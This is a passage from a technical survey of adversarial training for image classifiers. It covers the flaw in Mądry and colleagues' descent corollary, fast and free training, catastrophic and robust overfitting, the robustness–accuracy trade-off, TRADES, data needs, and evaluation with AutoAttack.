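When PGD finds only a local maximum, Mądry and colleagues apply the theorem to a smaller allowed set in which that perturbation maximises the loss. The update then lowers the loss against an attacker confined to that set, who is weaker than the one in the objective. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) shows that when the loss is smooth enough, a stricter condition than ReLU networks satisfy, the error in the weight gradient is limited by how far the attack falls short of the true maximum. For ordinary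 networks, the support is empirical. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to inexact attacks and relies instead on the method's good record, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

The third problem, which went unnoticed for longer, is an error in a corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from the theorem. They claimed that the direction opposite the gradient at any maximiser is a descent direction for φ, as long as that gradient is not zero. But several perturbations may tie for the maximum, and the slope given by the theorem then depends on all of them. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the error.

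A two-weight example is enough to see it. Let the attacker have two options, which lead to the losses in

$$\phi(\theta)=\max(\theta_1+2\theta_2,\;\theta_1-2\theta_2).$$

(A real loss can't be negative, but adding the same constant to both losses wouldn't change the argument.) At the origin both losses are 0, so both options are maximisers. Their gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Suppose the attack returns the first option. The loop steps against its gradient to (−η, −2η), which lowers the first loss to −5η but raises the second to 3η. φ therefore rises from 0 to 3η, and a smaller learning rate would not have prevented the increase. A descent direction does exist, since moving to (−η, 0) lowers both losses to −η.

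In their proof, Mądry and colleagues correctly found that the slope of φ along the gradient of a maximiser is positive, but wrongly concluded that φ must decrease in the opposite direction. That holds for a smooth function, whose slopes in opposite directions have opposite signs, but at a kink both can be positive. The simplest case is |θ| at zero, which Cevher (2023) uses as a counterexample in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at EPFL. This function is the largest value of θδ for δ between −1 and 1, the same expression as in the toy game above. Since θ = 0 is already the minimum of |θ|, no direction could have helped there. The two-weight example is a stronger counterexample to the corollary because it has a better point right next to the origin.

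Exact ties are probably less rare than landing on a ReLU's kink, because minimising a maximum tends to lead towards them. Training lowers the loss on the worst attack until another is equally bad, and then either can be the worst. The restart experiments described earlier, in which PGD found many distant perturbations with nearly the same loss, also suggest that near ties are common. Cevher makes this point with a similar experiment in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*.

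A near tie limits the learning rate but does not contradict the theorem. If the two-weight example starts at (0, 0.01), the first option is the only maximiser and φ is 0.02. Stepping against that option's gradient then lowers φ if the learning rate η is small enough, but with any η above about 0.013, the step overshoots the kink and raises φ.

### How much the flaw matters

Latorre and colleagues proposed a fix called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which collects several strong perturbations for the same weights and looks for a direction that reduces the loss on all of them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) discusses DDi for text models and describes the calculation as finding the best weighted combination of the perturbations' gradients. In the two-weight example, the best combination is an equal mix of (1, 2) and (1, −2), which gives (1, 0).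 Stepping against this vector lowers φ.

In experiments on CIFAR10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and made training more stable. These gains came on networks with smooth activations instead of ReLUs and without batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics of the current batch. PGD still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues said that current theory could not explain why. In his lecture, Cevher, a co-author, said of the missing descent guarantee, "In practice however, the lack of descent does not seem to matter."

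Part of the reason may be that the next attack corrects the mistake. In the two-weight example, the bad step ends at (−η, −2η), where the second option is the only maximiser. The next round therefore finds that option, steps against (1, −2), and arrives at (−2η, 0). There φ is −2η, the same value that two steps in the ideal direction would have reached, even though the first step increased φ.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a form of Danskin's theorem for convex losses, in which the gradient at any one maximiser is always a subgradient of φ, the substitute for a gradient at a kink. Methods that follow subgradients with shrinking steps converge to the minimum, even though single steps may raise the loss. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so this guarantee does not apply to it. The correction also depends on an attack strong enough to find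 the second option once it becomes the worst.

Cevher and his collaborators also object to the loss that the attacker maximises. Suppose an image's correct label is "dog". One perturbation leads the network to give 49% to dog and 51% to cat, so it misclassifies the image, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.71. Another spreads the probability over four labels, with 26% on dog and less on each of the others. The network is still right, but the loss is 1.35. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers the second perturbation, so the network may train on an image that it classifies correctly when another perturbation would have fooled it. Their alternative, BETA, finds the perturbation that most favours each wrong label over the right one, then trains on the most successful of these. In the CIFAR10 results that Cevher presents, ten-step BETA and ten-step PGD training scored 44.3% and 44.4%, each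 at its best point in training, against APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The choice of loss therefore seems to have made little difference to peak robustness, at least in that comparison.

The most direct evidence that the loop works is the steady fall in adversarial loss that Mądry and colleagues reported during training on both MNIST and CIFAR10. They also reported that, by the end of training, their MNIST network and their larger CIFAR10 network correctly classified every training image under the PGD attack. They used PGD for both training and measurement, so they may have missed some damaging perturbations, but the result makes it hard to blame the networks' remaining weaknesses on bad descent directions.

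### What the 2017 networks achieved

The small MNIST network had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image), followed by a layer of 1,024 units. For CIFAR10, Mądry and colleagues used a residual network, a deep design with shortcuts between layers, and a variant with layers ten times as wide. They also randomly cropped and flipped the CIFAR10 training images, a standard way to add variety. The attacks used the settings described earlier, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8 for CIFAR10.

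On MNIST, the adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 98.8%, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training, and its accuracy under the strongest PGD attack was 89.3%. The wide CIFAR10 network lost much more clean accuracy, scoring 87.3% compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy against 20-step PGD was 45.8%, compared with 3.5% for the ordinarily trained version, but Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory". Later models have done much better.

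Under attack, the CIFAR10 network correctly classified all 50,000 training images but only 45.8% of test images. Training had solved its problem on the training images, but more than half of that robustness did not extend to new ones.

Mądry and colleagues also ran black-box attacks with perturbations made on substitute networks, and the results depended heavily on how the substitute was trained. The adversarially trained wide CIFAR10 network had 50.0% accuracy against seven-step PGD using its own gradients and 64.2% against perturbations from an independently trained copy that was also adversarially trained. Against perturbations from an ordinarily trained copy, its accuracy was 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy. The same transfer attack between two ordinarily trained wide networks reduced accuracy to 0.0%. Perturbations from an ordinary network therefore do little to fool the adversarially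 trained one, and testing with them alone would badly overstate its robustness. On MNIST, accuracy against the strongest PGD attack was 95.7% when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy, about six points higher than in the white-box test.

They looked for an explanation in the gradients. For two ordinarily trained MNIST networks with different random starting weights, the gradients at the same image pointed in somewhat similar directions, so a step that hurt one network tended to hurt the other. After training on FGSM examples, the gradients of two such networks had much less in common. (They ran this comparison on networks trained with FGSM, not PGD.)

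This robustness doesn't automatically extend to larger perturbations. When Mądry and colleagues varied the attack's ε, accuracy was at least as high at smaller values as at the training ε, but on MNIST it dropped sharply soon after ε passed the training value of 0.3.

The MNIST network is small enough to inspect, and what it learned probably explains the sharp drop in its accuracy. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those had a single nonzero weight, so it acted on one pixel at a time instead of detecting patterns. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below some threshold and a rescaled copy of any pixel above it. Since MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, thresholding removes most of what an attacker can do. If the threshold were 0.4, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 could not push a black pixel past it, but one with a budget of 0.45 could push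 black pixels past it all over the image. CIFAR10's colours vary continuously, so thresholding doesn't give similar protection there, which may be one reason for the difference between 89.3% and 45.8%.

Building these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, did not make them robust. Mądry and colleagues tried this, and included the strongly uneven preferences among the ten digits that they had seen in the adversarially trained network's final layer. A simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

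They also reported that the MNIST network, though trained for an ℓ∞ budget, kept good accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 4.5, some of which could confuse a person. This result deserves more caution than the ℓ∞ ones because it came from PGD alone, and PGD relies on gradients. A thresholding filter gives a zero gradient for every pixel below its threshold, so the attack may have had little gradient information to use.

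### Robustness needs a larger network

It is harder to classify every point in a box around each image correctly than to classify only the image at its centre. A straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through the squares around them, so separating the squares may require a far more crooked boundary. Madry and colleagues therefore expected robust networks to need more capacity (broadly, more filters and units), and tested this by training networks of different sizes separately on clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples.

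On MNIST, Madry et al. started with a network that had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units, then kept doubling its size. With ordinary training, even small networks became accurate. With PGD training at ε = 0.3, the smallest ones gave every image the same label.

The collapse makes sense as a solution to the min-max problem. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, and no perturbation can raise it. If a small network that uses the image can't get its loss under attack below 2.3, ignoring the image gives a lower training loss. The network's clean and robust accuracy are then both about 10%.

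Larger networks escaped this trap, and their adversarial loss kept falling as their size increased. Ordinary training also made larger networks somewhat more resistant to one-step attacks, especially at small budgets, but size alone did not protect them from PGD. The accuracies on CIFAR10 at ε = 8 were:

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
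| Simple, FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

For PGD training, making the layers ten times as wide added 7.9 points to clean accuracy but only 2.1 points to accuracy against 20-step PGD. On this dataset, the extra capacity mostly reduced the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. The MNIST collapse is stronger evidence that capacity matters for robustness.

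In the FGSM rows, both networks were more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones (95.1% against 90.3% for the wide network), but they misclassified every image attacked with PGD. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation and takes only one step, so it produces a narrow range of patterns. A network can learn to infer the label from those patterns instead of learning to withstand the attack. At smaller budgets, the loss is closer to linear around each image, so FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD, and training on them is a reasonable substitute for PGD training.

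## What the training costs and how it fails

### Counting the gradient passes

The attack uses most of the compute in adversarial training. Each PGD step needs one gradient pass (forward and backward through the network), and the weight update needs one more. Training with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training of the same network for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data). Mądry and colleagues' seven-step CIFAR10 attack multiplies the compute by about eight, and their 40-step MNIST attack by about 41.

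Measured times come close to this count. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported that a wide CIFAR10 network took 780 minutes to train ordinarily and 5,418 minutes with a seven-step attack, about seven times as long. Most laboratories lacked the hardware to train robust networks on ImageNet, for which two earlier groups had needed 53 and 128 GPUs.

### Free and fast training

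Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training removes the separate attack passes. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the input with almost no extra computation. After each pass, the method updates the weights and moves the perturbation by one step of size ε, clipped to the budget. It repeats each batch m times in a row to give every image several attack steps, and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total work constant. Each attack step uses a gradient from before the latest weight update, so the attack is always slightly out of date.

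With m = 8, free training took 785 minutes. The network reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.3% accuracy against 20-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 87.3% and 45.5% after seven-step PGD training. With m = 2, robust accuracy was only 33.4%. Raising m from 8 to 10 lowered clean accuracy by two points and did not improve robustness.

In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter went back to FGSM but started it from a random point in the permitted box. Their method needs two gradient passes per batch, one for the attack and one for the update. With a step of 1.25ε, a modest CIFAR10 network trained in 12 minutes and scored 46.1% against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. They concluded that the method was as effective as PGD training, which is fair compared with the 2017 result of 45.8%. But when they trained the same network using seven-step PGD and the same engineering improvements,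 it scored 50.7% and took 69 minutes.

They also measured how long each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy:

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, 2017 set-up | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Seven-step PGD, improved set-up | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8, improved set-up | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| Fast, improved set-up | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Time per epoch is nearly proportional to the number of gradient passes. In the improved set-up, an epoch of fast training takes 1.9 times as long as an epoch of free training, which uses one pass per batch, and an epoch of PGD training takes 8.0 times as long. Most of the saving came from changes unrelated to the attack. A smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer epochs cut PGD training from 4,966 minutes to 17.5. Replacing PGD with FGSM then cut the time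 by a factor of 2.8.

On ImageNet at ε = 2 (on the 0–255 scale), fast training took 12 hours on four GPUs and free training took 52. Both networks had a robust accuracy of about 43%, although the free one had higher clean accuracy (64.4% against 60.9%). Fast training makes sense for trying out ideas, or when PGD would take too much compute. For a final model, the additional PGD steps are usually worth the extra compute, partly because one-step training can fail without warning.

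### Catastrophic overfitting

When Wong and colleagues started FGSM from the unmodified image instead of a random point, the trained network had a clean accuracy of 85.2% and a PGD accuracy of 0.00%. The network had been robust earlier in training but suddenly lost that robustness. They named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it may explain why earlier attempts at FGSM training, such as those in 2017, had failed. According to *SORA* (2026), accuracy against PGD falls to 0% within a few epochs while accuracy against FGSM rises quickly. A developer who watches only the training loss will therefore miss the collapse.

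Wong and colleagues blamed the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces. Starting from zero, FGSM moves each pixel by exactly ε or not at all, so the network never trains on perturbations in between. A random start with a step of 2ε has much the same effect, because a pixel that starts at −ε and moves up by 2ε lands on ε, and clipping returns any pixel that started higher to ε. That version also scored 0.00%. With a step of 1.25ε, about 62.5% of the pixels reach the edge of the allowed range and the rest stop inside it.

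Random starts make a collapse less likely but don't rule it out. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) lists benchmark results under AutoAttack. The random-start method of Wong and colleagues averaged 43.1% accuracy on CIFAR10, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. N-FGSM, which uses stronger noise and skips the clipping, averaged 47.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

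Recent work looks for the cause in what happens just before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the FGSM step starts to lower the loss on a few training images, when it should raise it. The study calls these abnormal adversarial examples and prevents the collapse by adding a penalty that discourages them. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data and the network learns to react to it. In this comparison, FGSM's perturbations would act as the planted pattern, but by accident.

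Pan trained a CIFAR10 network with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches to track them through a collapse. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions). FGSM had stopped finding damaging perturbations, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

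Pan also saved a running average of recent weights, which stayed robust throughout this window. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Because the loss is nearly flat along this line, gradient descent has almost no push back towards the robust weights. This fits well with the other explanations. Once the attack is weak, the loss it produces is a poor measure of robustness, and the weights can drift.

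Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan combined this with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. The mean AutoAttack accuracy with resets was 50.45%, almost the same as the 50.49% of multi-step PGD training with averaged weights. A reset that comes even one epoch late can fail. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.6%, but a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%.

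This is a single-author preprint with few runs, and Pan acknowledges that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails to rescue plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well. Most developers would benefit from measuring PGD accuracy on held-out images every epoch, with enough steps. During Pan's collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network.

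### Robust overfitting

Training against multi-step PGD largely avoids this sudden collapse, but robustness on test images still declines gradually late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the 2017 CIFAR10 experiment and tracked accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. Ordinary networks rarely show this decline in test accuracy, so people usually train them for as long as possible. Doing the same in adversarial training loses a good part of the robustness.

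Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4%. When they continued training a published ImageNet network at ε = 4, it fell from 37.3% to an average of 14.5%, although the final figure varied a lot. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that larger perturbation budgets make the problem worse, with only a mild decline on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2.

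The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured PGD accuracy on them during training, and kept the weights that scored best. They compared this with standard ways to limit overfitting, using a modest CIFAR10 network at ε = 8:

| Remedy | Robust accuracy at its peak | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
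| Penalty on absolute weights (ℓ1) | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights (ℓ2) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (hide a patch of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blend pairs of images and labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |

For early stopping, the second figure is for the weights it kept. When training ran to the end, none of the alternatives did better than early stopping. Early stopping requires only some held-out images and a regular PGD test, so there is little reason to leave it out.

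The cause of robust overfitting is less clear. Excess network size alone doesn't explain it, since Rice and colleagues found that longer training hurt at every width, while wider networks did better both at their peak and at the end. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists the main suspected causes as sharp loss landscapes and memorisation of training examples that the network cannot classify robustly in a way that generalises. The 2025 study of abnormal adversarial examples also links both forms of overfitting to memorising particular training patterns. These accounts overlap, and none yet predicts when the decline will start.

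Weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, targets the sharpness. It adds a second attacker, who may shift the weights by a small $v$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v\|\le\gamma\|\theta\|}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Suppose there is one weight, and the adversarial loss has two valleys, $0.10+50(\theta-1)^2$ and $0.15+2(\theta-3)^2$. Adversarial training favors the first because it is deeper. If an attacker can shift the weight by 0.1, the worst loss is 0.60 at the bottom of the first valley and 0.17 at the bottom of the second, so weight perturbation favors the second, which is flatter. Choosing the perturbation $v$ with a single gradient step raises the number of passes per batch from K + 1 to K + 2, a modest increase when K is 7. Weight perturbation is worth considering when robust accuracy is still far higher on training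 images than on test images after early stopping.

Weight averaging takes even less computation, because it needs no further gradients. In the benchmark that Pan reports, it raised the AutoAttack score of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100. Both versions already used the weights that did best on held-out images, so averaging improved on early stopping alone.

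### Why clean accuracy falls

Even a training run that avoids both kinds of overfitting usually produces a network with lower clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a statistical model in which no training method could avoid this loss. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

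$$x_1=\begin{cases}\;\;\,y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\ldots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1).$$

With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on that average.

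Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, twice η. For an input with label +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.06, which moves the centre of their average from 0.03 to −0.03. The accuracy of the classifier that uses this average falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, and a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues call the strong feature robust and the weak ones non-robust.

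A cleverer combination of the features cannot escape the problem. Consider inputs whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features point to −1. Without an attack, 5% of inputs with label −1 look like this, and a classifier has to answer −1 to get them right. Under the attack, 95% of inputs with label +1 look exactly the same, and a classifier has to answer +1 to get those right. Each percentage point of clean accuracy given up here can therefore buy as much as 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, a classifier with a clean error of $e$ has a robust accuracy of at most

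$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e .$$

With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is also 95%, which a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a standard kind of linear classifier on this data, ordinary training gives under 1% robust accuracy while adversarial training gives 95%. The robust classifier has lower clean accuracy because it ignores useful information that an attacker can manipulate.

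In the model, the data distribution is known perfectly, so more data would not help. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST. The drop in clean accuracy appeared as the training set grew.

One objection is that the attack in this model changes what the input really is. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the perturbed inputs are not proper adversarial examples under its definition. The numbers above partly support this objection. For an attacked input whose weak features average −0.03, the weak features favour the label −1 by a factor of about $e^{18}$, while the strong feature favours +1 by a factor of only 19. Anyone who saw only the input should answer −1. The attacker has changed each feature only slightly, but has moved the input to a region where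 nearly all the genuine examples belong to the other class.

### Whether the trade-off is inevitable

The impossibility result depends on the attacker being able to change an input enough to move it into the other class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether this is possible on real images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. On CIFAR10, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance. The usual attack budget of 0.031 is less than a sixth of that distance. They found similar results on MNIST, street-number photographs and a subset of ImageNet after removing a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

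If classes are at least 2ε apart, giving every input the label of the nearest class yields a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. On CIFAR10, an attacked training image is at most 0.031 from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other, so its label stays the same.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the data itself. In their experiments, adversarially trained networks had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed those gaps for some methods and improved both clean and robust accuracy on test images.

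A good classifier can exist without being learnable from the available images. The nearest-class rule requires knowing where each class lies, including all the images outside the training set. Separation is also easy to achieve in high dimensions. If 50,000 images of random noise were labeled by coin tosses, they would be even further apart than CIFAR10 images, yet nobody could predict the labels of new ones. Yang and colleagues' result shows that overlapping classes are probably not the obstacle on these datasets, but it doesn't show how much data or computation a developer would need to avoid losing clean accuracy.

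### Setting the balance with TRADES

While the trade-off persists, a developer may want to choose how to balance clean accuracy against robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, which has a setting for this, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from the fact that an input can fail a robustness test in two ways. Either the classifier gets the original wrong, or it gets the original right but the decision boundary is within the attacker's reach. Robust error is therefore the sum of clean error and what they call boundary error.

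TRADES has one term for each. For a network with several labels, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version that amounts to

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are equal and grows as they differ more. The first term penalizes wrong answers on the original image, and the second penalizes changes in the network's answer on nearby images. A larger β puts more weight on robustness.

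Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% on the worst perturbed one. The TRADES loss adds −log 0.9, or 0.11, to β times the divergence between the two predictions, which is 0.31. The total is 0.42 with β = 1 and 1.66 with β = 5. The Madry objective uses only the perturbed image and gives −log 0.6, or 0.51. Setting β very high leads to a network that gives the same answer for every image, so perturbations don't change its output but it is useless as a classifier.

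TRADES won a 2018 robustness contest with about 2,000 submissions, and Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with at most 47% for earlier defences. Rice and colleagues later showed that much of this advantage came from stopping training at the right time. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Ordinary PGD training, stopped early on the same wide architecture, reached 57.7% under the attack Zhang and colleagues had used, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. TRADES is therefore worth using mainly when a developer needs to adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy, or has many unlabelled images.

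### The need for more data

The 2017 CIFAR10 network was less than half as robust on test images as on training images, which suggests that standard datasets may be too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, even on a very simple problem.

In their model, each class is a cloud of points around a centre, $\theta^\star$ for label +1 and $-\theta^\star$ for label −1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of $d$ dimensions. Let $d$ = 10,000 and σ = 5, and let every entry of $\theta^\star$ be 1. A learner can use a single example with label +1 as the weight vector of a linear classifier. The noise in the individual weights is large, but it mostly cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 terms. On new inputs, the margin averages 10,000 with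 a standard deviation of about 2,600, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%.

An ℓ∞ attacker lowers that margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, in which noise does not cancel. Here the sum is about 40,700, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 lowers the margin by about 20,300 and defeats the classifier nearly every time. If the learner averages 25 examples, the noise in each weight shrinks from 5 to 1 and the sum falls to about 11,700. The attacker can then lower the margin by only 5,800, and the classifier withstands almost every attack.

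Schmidt and colleagues proved that this limit applies to every learning method. When one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, robust learning needs a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, up to a factor of log $d$. With the budget $\varepsilon$ fixed, going from a CIFAR10 image ($d = 3{,}072$) to a standard ImageNet image ($d = 150{,}528$) would multiply the requirement by about seven. These figures are only a guide, because the proof assumes Gaussian data and real images are not Gaussian. Schmidt and colleagues also showed that, for data with two possible values per feature, a classifier that first thresholds its inputs avoids the extra requirement. This is consistent with the thresholding filters that the 2017 MNIST network learned.

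Much of the extra data does not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. Stability depends only on whether the prediction changes under attack, so a developer can measure and improve it on unlabelled images, as with the second term of TRADES. An ordinary network can also label the extra images. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled this way to their CIFAR10 training and, with early stopping, reached 59.8% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for early stopping alone. No other addition they tested clearly improved on early stopping. Without early stopping, robust accuracy with the extra images fluctuated so much that its average at the end was 52.9%.

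More data does not reliably recover the lost clean accuracy. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) discusses a proof that a larger training set can widen the gap between robust and standard models, and studies cases in which more data lowers a robust model's accuracy on unmodified images. Extra images are most likely to help when robust accuracy is high in training but low in testing. They are less likely to help when a network can't fit its perturbed training images, which suggests that the network has too little capacity or the perturbation budget is too large.

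If no suitable collection of images exists, a generative model can produce one. Each generated image adds to the training compute, as a real one does, because the attack has to run on it too. Developers should check that the generated images aren't close copies of test images because, as Pan notes, information that leaks from the test set into training choices can unfairly favour some methods.

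## How to test a robust model, and why adversarial training became the default

Many defences published between 2017 and 2020 showed high robust accuracy because they were tested with weak attacks. Models adversarially trained against PGD kept much more of their reported accuracy when other groups attacked them, which is the main reason this method became the default.

### The testing procedure

The first step is to write down the claim, including the norm, the budget, the pixel scale and what the attacker knows. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give an example of a good claim, which is 90% accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8 on the 0–255 scale) against an attacker with full white-box access. They argue that the claim should not depend on limiting the attacker's computing time. If an adversarial example takes one second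 to find on one model and ten seconds on another, the second model is no more robust.

The next step is a strong standard attack. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed as a minimum test for any new defence. It has no settings to tune, so a developer can't accidentally choose ones that flatter the defence. It combines four attacks:

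- APGD on the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57 and then more often, up to 100. If the loss has stopped rising reliably, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.
- APGD on a second loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most plausible wrong labels.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
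- Square Attack, the random search from the MNIST contest, which needs only the model's output scores.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy can fail on a very confident network. Suppose there are two labels, with scores of 100 for the right one and 0 for the other. The right label's probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, the gradient becomes zero, and PGD stays where it is. Dividing both scores by 100 leaves the decision unchanged but lowers the probability to 73%, and the gradient comes back. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is immune to this kind of rescaling:

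$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for label $i$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the right label scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5, and multiplying every score by 100 still gives −0.5. The loss becomes positive only when the network picks a wrong label. The choice of loss can greatly affect the measured robustness. One CIFAR10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. APGD on cross-entropy lowered it only to 79.7%, while the full AutoAttack lowered it to 40.2%.

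An image counts as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives an example with 50 CIFAR10 images, 46 of which the network classifies correctly without an attack. APGD on cross-entropy fools 19 of those 46. APGD on the DLR loss then fools one of the remaining 27, which leaves a robust accuracy of 26/50, or 52%. A simple PGD attack had given 58%. With only 50 images, the sampling error alone is about 7 points either way, so a proper test uses the whole test set, on which the same network's robust accuracy is 59.5%.

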